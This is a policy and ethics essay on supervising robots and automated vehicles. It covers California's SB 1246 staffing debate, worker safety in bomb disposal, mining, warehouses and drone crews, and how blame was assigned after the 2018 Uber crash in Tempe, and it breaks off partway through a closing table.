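Congress could still override the law before 2028. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) notes that the SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill introduced in February, would displace state rules on automated vehicles, but calls its passage speculative. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes another federal bill as unlikely to advance in this Congress. That bill would order NHTSA to set minimum standards for how vehicles behave around emergency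 crews.

### Why California dropped its staffing ratio

The April 2026 version of SB 1246 would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles and a technician at the scene of an incident within 10 minutes. By May the ratio was one to five. In June it was removed on the advice of the Assembly's transport committee, though some online summaries of the law still list it.

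The case for a ratio is strongest where a company won't disclose how its service works, because an inspector can count the people in a control room and the vehicles on the road without access to any logs. A ratio also applies before anything has gone wrong, so a company doesn't first learn during a blackout that it employs too few people. The bill's sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, cited the San Francisco blackout as proof that existing rules were inadequate.

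The research behind the bill's original ratio was less convincing. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervised best with five to seven automated vehicles and could cope with up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and intervene unnecessarily. The ratio would therefore have required companies to staff at a level where supervision got worse in this study.

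The study also examined the task of watching vehicles on its own. Five vehicles may be a good limit for a person who watches them, but there is no particular reason to apply it to a remote assistant who only answers requests.

The committee also objected that the same research suggested somewhat higher ratios were still safe, that the vehicles would improve, and that the 30-second rule for emergency calls was about to take effect and deserved a trial. It rejected fixed arrival times for technicians because of California's traffic. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized lawmakers for interfering with rules that the DMV had already put through three rounds of comment. China's loosening of its own ratio supports the committee's point that the vehicles would improve.

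A performance requirement limits how long anyone may wait and leaves the staffing to the company. Take the fleet from the earlier example, in which 1,000 robots each ask for help once every two hours and an answer takes a minute. Suppose that a regulator wants at least 97% of requests answered within 30 seconds. With Erlang's formula, the share that waits longer than a time t is

P × e^(−(N − a) × t / time per answer),

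where P is the chance that a request has to wait at all, N the number of supervisors and a the offered load. For 12 supervisors this gives 0.18 × e^(−(12 − 8.3) × 0.5) ≈ 0.03, so 12 are just enough, or one for every 83 robots. A ratio of one to five would require 200 people, who would be busy about 4% of the time. Besides the cost, that would leave them with the long empty stretches in which attention fails.

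In the emergency from that example, 300 of the robots each start asking for help ten times an hour, and the company needs about 61 supervisors to meet the same standard. A staff of 200 could easily handle the extra requests, but a staff of 12 would fail within minutes. A company with 12 supervisors could therefore meet the requirement on every ordinary day of the year and report excellent averages, yet still fail in an emergency.

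Performance requirements are still the better basis for a permanent law, because they measure what a stranded passenger or a blocked ambulance crew experiences, and because companies can meet them by improving their robots. But they need a test under surge conditions, which SB 1246 lacks. Before renewing a permit, the DMV could ask the company to show how long its vehicles would wait for help if a third of them needed it at once. A ratio makes sense for a new service with no record to test, if the regulator bases it on the work supervisors actually do and lets it expire once the company can show its response times.

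## Removing people from danger and strain

Staffing rules mostly protect people who depend on a robot service or share the street with it. Companies and armies usually make a different argument on behalf of the workers, which is that they suffer less harm the less they are involved. It rests on three premises:

1. Being present at a task, or involved in it, exposes a person to harm.
2. The robot does the task no worse than the person did.
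3. The harm does not pass to someone else.

If all of these hold, replacing people with robots reduces the harm that individuals suffer. But a bomb-disposal technician who steers a robot from several hundred yards away is still as involved in the work as before, even though the blast can't reach them. Distance clearly protects people from explosions and traffic, but much less clearly from distress.

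### Bomb disposal and supply runs

The argument is strongest in bomb disposal. By October 2006, ground robots had responded to more than 11,000 situations involving improvised bombs, according to the US military's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*. An executive at the company that makes the Talon robot told Tufts Journal (2010) that robots disarmed roughly 75% of such bombs, though he had a commercial interest in the claim. A sergeant quoted by AFCEA, a military electronics association, estimated that well over 100 people were alive because of the robots, but acknowledged that an exact figure was difficult to give.

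The sergeant reasoned that a blast that wrecked a robot would have killed a person standing there. This probably overstates how many lives robots save, since without them some technicians would have kept their distance or blown up the bomb where it lay. Still, when a robot goes up to the bomb, no person has to face the danger of approaching it. The danger returns if the robot breaks down and a technician has to walk to the bomb.

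Ukraine uses ground robots on a much larger scale. The robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs near the front, where Russian drones have made ordinary vehicles almost unusable. Mission counts don't show how many lives the robots saved, because soldiers might never have attempted some of these runs. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts the robots' share of medical evacuations at 0.3% at most.

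These robots still need crews. A Ukrainian captain quoted in Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* said his side had so far reduced the risk but not the number of personnel.

### Driverless trucks and the people around them

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks for more than ten years, but published comparisons of incident rates don't agree. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate of haul-truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced driverless trucks. It cites *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), whose summary gives a far smaller difference. Manually driven trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks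 averaged 866, about 11% fewer.

Both figures could be right if the whole mine became safer over the period, because incidents would then fall steeply over time even though the two kinds of truck differed little. In that case, the 11% is the better estimate of automation's own effect. BHP claims a much larger effect, with 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. However, that comparison is between different mines and covers only collisions.

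An 11% reduction understates the benefit to drivers, because an incident can't injure a driver who isn't in the truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a lightning strike on a driverless truck on a ramp, which blew up a tyre and damaged the cab but hurt nobody. In another incident, an empty driverless truck slid into the path of a loaded one after heavy rain, and neither truck had anyone aboard.

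The remaining danger is to people who share the site with the trucks. Of 53 incident summaries that Western Australia's regulator published for 2010 to 2021, 18 describe a vehicle with a driver crossing the path of a driverless truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a 2014 collision. A control room operator directed a truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know about the turn, and the truck hit the cart, leaving the driver with minor injuries.

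Recovering stopped trucks creates another danger. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped, as they should, when a communications trailer failed. Two workers went to drive them away manually. The trucks had stayed stopped partly because they detected the workers' vehicles nearby. When staff deactivated those vehicles in the system, the trucks returned to automatic operation and moved forward as the workers were boarding. One worker was already in the cab and braked; the other stepped out of the way.

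Stopping safely lets a robot request help and wait for it, but someone may then have to go out to the machine. During the San Francisco blackout, crews had to work in traffic to retrieve Waymo's stopped cars. *Emerging Ergonomics Issues and Opportunities in Mining* cites a 1988 study that found a similar problem in factories, where automation reduced injuries from handling materials but increased certain injuries among maintenance staff.

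### Fewer severe injuries at Amazon, more minor ones

Workers spared one kind of harm can also suffer another. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses, some with robots and some without, between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work and as non-severe otherwise, even if it led to lighter duties. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

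The robots took over long walks and heavy lifting, which explains the fall in severe injuries. The remaining workers did fewer kinds of task, at a faster pace. In posts analysed for George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), workers at robotic sites called the job less exhausting but reported targets two to three times as high in some cases. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported in Carrier Management (2020), found targets of about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones.

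To test whether the pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues looked at the busiest periods, such as Black Friday and Prime Day. Sprains and strains, the injuries expected from fast repetitive work, rose relative to cuts, bruises and fractures, and this shift was larger at robotic sites than at traditional ones. They conclude that the pace explains at least part of the increase.

Whether workers are better off on balance depends on the initial mix of injuries and on how severe injuries are weighed against non-severe ones. If a traditional warehouse has 4 severe and 4 non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers, the study's percentages imply 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe in a robotic one. Total injuries rise from 8 to 9.5, but workers are still better off if a severe injury is at least twice as bad as a non-severe one. That seems plausible for a broken leg and a sprained wrist, but less so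 if the non-severe injury becomes a shoulder problem that lasts for years, which records of missed workdays would not show.

If each worker also handles twice as many items, severe injuries per item fall by 70% and non-severe injuries per item fall slightly. A company can therefore truthfully say that robots made each delivery safer, even though the person at the picking station is more likely to get hurt than before.

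Other comparisons of Amazon's sites seem to contradict the study. Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% more common at robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget. Reveal seems to have counted some injuries as serious that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe, which could explain much of the disagreement. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries overall and of injuries that caused lost working time. Its figures cover a later period, and it doesn't say whether the sites were otherwise comparable.

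I'd put it down to management more than to machines.

Managers set the picking targets, so a company could keep the robots, lower the targets and give up some of the extra output in exchange for fewer strains.

### Drone crews are far away but still involved

The crew of a military drone may sit thousands of miles from the people they watch. The crew are physically safe, but they follow those people for hours, decide when to fire and then look at the result. If this involvement causes distress, working from a distance should not be enough to prevent it.

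Drone pilots are best compared with pilots who do similar work from inside an aircraft. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) examined the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or counselling cases per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for the other pilots. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age, length of service, deployments and earlier mental health problems. Drone pilots therefore fared about as well as pilots in the air, and the study found no mental health benefit from distance.

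Drone crews appear to have lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than ground troops. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. They cite rates of 10–18% among personnel returning from deployment. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, and compare this with the same 10–18% range for combat troops.

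These gaps are hard to interpret. New cases over two years and the share of returning troops who have symptoms are different measures. A formal diagnosis requires exposure to threatened death or serious injury, so a person at a screen may not qualify, however bad the symptoms are. Stigma may keep others from reporting symptoms. Chappelle and colleagues note that medical records showed PTSD in less than 1% of drone operators, well below their survey's figure. Xue and colleagues write in one place that drone operators' rates match or exceed those of some combat troops, and in another that they are lower. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* found no clinical PTSD among Israeli drone operators, but the sample was small and had no comparison group.

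According to Xue and colleagues, crews who only carry out surveillance report less guilt than those who also fire weapons, but they watch people suffer and can feel helpless because they can't intervene. Taking the decision away from someone who still has to watch may therefore relieve only part of the distress.

Much of the strain also comes from ordinary working conditions. In another survey by Chappelle and colleagues, drone crews named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their worst sources of stress. A commander can improve all of these without changing who decides whether to fire.

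### Strain in civilian control rooms

The most detailed account of civilian supervisors comes from mining. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a controller who described looking after an average of 25 trucks, and planning their work, as "relentless". In a crewed mine, the drivers did some of that thinking themselves. Other controllers had expected automation to make their jobs easier but found that their jobs became harder.

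An observer of several control rooms saw people work past the end of their 12-hour shifts and go without a break for up to six hours, and sometimes for a whole shift, often because nobody could replace them. Some companies made controllers write reports by hand on events that the software had already recorded. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a shortage of controllers overloads those who remain, and some of them burn out and leave.

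These are interviews and observations, so they can't show how common such strain is or whether truck drivers had less of it. There is even less evidence about robotaxi assistants. The companies' letters to Senator Markey give shifts and breaks but no rates of burnout, anxiety or sick leave. Assistants who answer requests about parked vans probably have an easier time than drone crews, but they also deal with collisions. A Waymo agent called the emergency services after a car hit a child in Santa Monica. A useful study would follow assistants and drivers for several years and record how many requests each assistant handled, since having too much or too little to do may cause strain.

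### Strawser's duty to protect soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that there is a moral duty to remove people from unnecessary danger in war. *Moral Predators* (2010) proposes a principle of unnecessary risk. Roughly, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.

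If a crewed aircraft and a drone could carry out a justified mission equally well, risking a pilot achieves nothing, so the commander must send the drone. Strawser compares this with bomb disposal, where hardly anyone thinks a technician should approach a bomb that a robot could handle.

The duty applies only to justified operations, and only if the drone is no worse at the job, including at telling civilians from fighters. Strawser acknowledges that his argument depends on this second condition. Most of his critics focus on harm to other people.

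One objection is that leaders who don't have to fear losing soldiers will use force more readily. Human Rights Watch raised this about autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity*, adding that the burden of war could shift from soldiers to civilians. In a hypothetical example, a government that must risk its own troops carries out 100 raids a year, which kill 2 of its soldiers and 10 civilians. With drones, it loses no soldiers but carries out 300 strikes a year. At the same rate of civilian deaths per operation, 30 civilians die. Even at half that rate, 15 die, more than the 12 soldiers and civilians killed in the raids.

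Strawser replies that a commander's duty to soldiers on a justified mission is certain, whereas future unjust wars are only a prediction. The objection would also count against body armour, which also reduces casualties for the side that has it. It seems wrong to keep soldiers in danger so that voters pay attention. But the objection is about how many operations governments decide on, and Strawser discusses only how to carry out an operation that has already been decided on. A commander can be right to choose the drone every time even if the existence of drones makes war more frequent. The better remedy is to control the decision to use force, for example by requiring a parliament's approval, though such controls may weaken when none of the country's own soldiers are killed.

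Paul Kahn objected to one-sided safety itself in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), written before armed drones became common. He argued that soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other. If one side faces no threat, it needs a different justification for killing, closer to the stricter rules that govern police. Strawser answers that people fighting for a just cause don't owe their opponents an equal chance to kill them. That seems right about fairness, but Kahn's point about stricter rules still holds, because a crew that can't be shot has less excuse for firing at someone who might be a farmer.

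Keeping crews out of danger could in principle make civilians safer too, because a person who is not in danger can wait, look again or call off a strike. Larry Lewis, a researcher with access to classified US data, concluded in 2013 that drone strikes in Afghanistan over one year had been about ten times as deadly to civilians as strikes by crewed aircraft, and suggested that better training could help. Outsiders can't check whether the two kinds of aircraft had comparable targets, but his result does show that being out of danger doesn't automatically make crews patient. Xue and colleagues add that people who live under drones report chronic fear and helplessness, but that researchers have studied them far less than the crews.

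### One supervisor and ten robots

Suppose ten people each drive a truck in a quarry. The company automates the trucks, and one of the ten becomes a distant supervisor of all of them. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries a year, on these assumptions:

- Each driver has a 3% chance of a serious injury in a year. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives 3.8 cases per 100 workers for transport and warehousing in 2022, so this is not extreme.
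- The supervisor's chance is 0.5%.
- Each robot needs someone to retrieve it once a week, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious injury each time.
- The trucks injure 0.1 other people a year on site before automation, and 10% fewer afterwards.

The last two columns repeat the calculation for a job in which each driver's risk is only 0.3%.

| Who is at risk | Quarry, before | Quarry, after | Safer job, before | Safer job, after |
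|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drivers | 0.300 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Recovery staff | 0 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Other people nearby | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Total | 0.400 | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.121 |

In the quarry, injuries fall by about 70%. Even if the robots were three times as dangerous to people nearby as the old trucks were, the total would still be lower. In the safer job, injuries barely fall. If the robots injured 10% more bystanders instead of 10% fewer, the total would rise to 0.141, above its original level. A delivery robot that replaces someone walking with a bag is closer to the safer job than to the quarry, so its effect on pedestrians matters more than the danger it spares the courier.

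The totals also don't show who agreed to which risks. Recovery staff can receive training, extra pay and a way to lock a robot before they touch it, but pedestrians get none of these. Nine of the ten drivers no longer have this job, which makes them safer but helps them only if they find other work that pays about as well.

The table has no row for strain because nobody has good figures for it. The tenth driver no longer faces dust, vibration and the risk of a crash, but now watches a screen and handles problems from ten machines. With enough colleagues to cover breaks, the driver is probably better off. If the company later gives the same person 25 trucks and nobody to take over at lunch, the injury figures will barely change, but the supervisor's working day will get much worse.

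## Who is blamed when a supervised robot causes harm

A supervisor who is safe from injury can still face prosecution if the robot hurts someone else. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver and the only person in the car, but did not charge Uber.

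### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
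| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
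| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, contrary to the account by Mutzenich and colleagues cited earlier. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

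Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a hazard required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the pause began. At that speed, the car covered about 19 metres during the pause. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

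Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result optimistic. However, a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down substantially before hitting it.

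### What Vasquez and Uber did

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Street lights lit the road, and a police officer driving the same car at night could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so Vasquez probably could not have seen Herzberg from as far away. But Vasquez needed to notice her from only about 240 feet away to prevent the crash.

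Vasquez's lawyers disputed what she was looking at. Kratter and Morrison (2022), in *Demand For Dismissal*, wrote that she was only listening to the programme, on a personal phone that lay on the passenger seat. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages. She had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed no such use. No trial settled which account was true.

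Either way, she wasn't watching the road, but if her lawyers were right, her employer had given her a second task that she couldn't do while watching it.

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to a single person, after a new tablet made the notes easier to enter. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had a camera pointing at each driver, but its supervisors rarely checked the videos. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine of them received more training and the rest lost their jobs. There is no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash.

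Uber's training shows how much it relied on its drivers. On a closed course, trainees practised spotting motorised dummies that crossed outside crosswalks. Uber therefore knew that people cross roads this way, yet it tested software that did not account for it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of protection against their complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame.

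### One defendant

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to the first office and advised it to get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen and when.

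In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. The county attorney described her as an ordinary driver, saying in a statement quoted by Phoenix New Times that people who get behind the wheel "have a responsibility to control and operate that vehicle safely".

Kratter and Morrison, for the defence, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the grand jury should instead have compared Vasquez with other people monitoring fully automated cars. The comparison matters because negligent homicide requires a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do in the same situation. When an ordinary driver looks away for five seconds, nobody is in control of the car, whereas a safety driver who does so leaves it to unfinished software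 that has worked on many earlier trips. The safety driver's lapse is easier to understand, though Vasquez was in the car to keep watch.

On 28 July 2023 the backup driver in the fatal Uber crash pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports that the prosecutor told the judge she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen once the company removed the second employee.

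### Testing the moral crumple zone

Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish posted a first version of the paper in April 2016, almost two years before the Tempe crash.

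The Tempe case fits the description only partly. Vasquez could brake or steer at any moment, had a clear view and knew the route, which she had completed 73 times in automated mode. Blaming her was at least partly justified, because she could have prevented the death by doing what she had agreed to do.

But her lapse was also a predictable result of how Uber had set up the job. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and the vigilance research described earlier supports that view. Other people could also have prevented the crash. An engineer could have kept Volvo's braking active, a manager could have kept the second employee, and a supervisor could have looked at the videos. The moral crumple zone therefore describes well how the criminal case concentrated responsibility on one person, but it does not settle whether she deserved any.

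Luck increased the difference between Vasquez's punishment and other people's. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened. The 18 drivers whom Uber caught using phones faced retraining or dismissal, while Vasquez faced a homicide charge because someone was crossing the road when she looked down. Criminal law often treats the same carelessness more severely when someone dies, with or without automation. But a company that employs hundreds of people to watch reliable machines can expect some of them to be looking away when they need to intervene, even if it can't know which ones.

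Managers are also prone to complacency. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term to Uber's decision to drop the second employee when testing seemed to be going well.

### How people divide the blame

A criminal court decides only whether the person or company on trial is guilty. It can't assign a share of the blame to someone the prosecutor hasn't charged. Experiments and civil trials are a better guide to where people think the blame belongs, because they let people divide it.

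In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to judge fictional crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver controlled the car, the second could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, causing the death by intervening when the main driver was about to act correctly. Participants blamed the second driver more, whether human or machine. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. When one was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would.

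The second kind of story resembles the Tempe crash. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that governments set safety standards instead of leaving the matter to the courts.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame supervisors because they don't realise how hard it is to supervise a machine. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash but still blamed mainly the driver. Explaining vigilance research to a jury may therefore help a supervisor less than a defence lawyer would hope.

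*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared crashes by automated cars with crashes by human drivers. Participants blamed the automated cars more, whether the situation was harder for the machine or for the human. This result is compatible with the earlier ones if people judge a machine strictly when it is the only driver but shift blame to a human who was supposed to be watching it. In that case, a company could reduce the blame on its product by adding a supervisor, even one who rarely prevents a crash. These findings may not carry over to juries, because all the participants judged short stories, while jurors hear weeks of evidence about what a company knew.

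In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal 2019 crash between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which Tesla said made him solely responsible.

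The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and later that month asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, the inattentive driver, as the experiments would predict. But most of the money Tesla had to pay was punishment for its own conduct, which suggests that the jury did not see the company as a minor contributor. Although McGee was a customer rather than an employee and had already settled with the victims, his case shows that a jury can find a supervisor careless and also hold the company responsible for a system that people were likely to misuse.

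### A law that removes the watcher

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of the question of blame in advance by defining when a car drives itself. Under the Act, a car drives autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that depends on continuous monitoring therefore doesn't qualify as self-driving, even if it does all the steering.

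In a car that qualifies as self-driving, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, this person can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They don't have to monitor the driving, but they must stay fit to drive, and must notice and act on a request to take over if the car gives enough warning. Once the time for the handover has run out, they are responsible for the driving again. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

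Companies take on the duties that the user gives up. A company that puts a self-driving car on the market is responsible for how it drives, and a licensed operating company must oversee journeys that have no user-in-charge. Regulators can fine either company or withdraw its permission. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if the car then kills or seriously injures someone, and managers can be prosecuted too.

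The immunity would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's car needed someone to watch it, so under the British rules she would still have been responsible as its driver. The Act mainly protects people when a company no longer requires them to watch the car.

The Act also isn't fully in force. The British government has said it aims to implement all of it in the second half of 2027, and would allow pilot schemes for driverless passenger services from spring 2026. Nobody has yet tested in court how the immunity works after a death.

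### Whether anyone is left to blame

If nobody has to watch, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
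2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. The machine can't be responsible itself, because punishing it would mean nothing.
4. Some of the harm that such machines do is therefore nobody's responsibility.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He considers the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, finds that none of them can properly be held responsible, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

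Few people would dispute the third premise for today's robots. The first premise is too strong if it requires someone to foresee the particular event. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible for a bite, even though nobody could have predicted which child it would bite. It is enough that they could foresee a risk of that kind and had a way to reduce it.

That weakens the second premise as well. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would switch between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" on that particular evening. But it was easy to foresee that someone would cross a city street outside a crosswalk, and Uber had chosen how the software would brake when it failed to anticipate such a crossing. Several people in the Tempe case could fairly have answered for the risk, so there was no responsibility gap. A real gap is more likely when a company has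 tested thoroughly and kept its safeguards, but the machine still does something that no reasonable test would have revealed.

One response is to make companies liable in advance, whether or not anyone was careless. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

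Such rules also affect what companies spend on safety. Suppose a serious accident costs $2 million and a $1 million software change would prevent it. A company that always pays the full cost saves $1 million by making the change. If it expects a court to assign two-thirds of the fault to the person who was supposed to be watching, the accident costs it only about $670,000, and the change no longer saves it money. This applies mainly to companies whose customers do the watching, such as Tesla, because an employer usually must pay for its employees' mistakes anyway.

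Someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. John Danaher argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people want to punish someone who deserves it, and that they may have no suitable target when a robot causes harm. If so, assigning liability in advance could compensate every victim without removing the pressure to blame someone, and the nearest supervisor would be the easiest target.

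### Control without constant watching

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that people can control a machine, in the sense that matters for responsibility, without operating or watching it, if two conditions hold. "Tracking" requires the machine to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

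Uber's test car failed the first condition even though a person was sitting in it. Everyone involved would have agreed that a car should avoid a woman crossing the road, wherever she crosses, but the software did not reliably respond to that reason. It is also doubtful that the second condition was met, because Uber's test programme had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who had been given those duties, lacked experience in safety management.

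A delivery robot could meet both conditions with nobody watching if it stops for pedestrians, waits against a wall when its software can't handle a situation, and has a named engineer who understands its limits. On this account, removing the person who monitors a robot need not reduce human control. Nor does having a monitor make up for a robot that doesn't respond to what matters.

The account is harder to use as a legal standard. Tracking is a matter of degree, since every robot misses something, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how often a robot may do so. Tracing can fail in a large company where each engineer understands only part of the system. Requiring the company to name a person who approves each release would help only if that person can refuse. Otherwise, blame would shift from the person in the car to an office employee who also had no power to prevent the harm.

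### A fair supervisory post

A court or an employer should ask, before blaming a supervisor, whether the job gave that person the information, time, authority and training needed for a reasonable chance of preventing the harm.

| Condition | What to ask | Vasquez in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could the person see the hazard and tell when the software was struggling? | Clear view of the road, but no sign that the software kept changing its classification |
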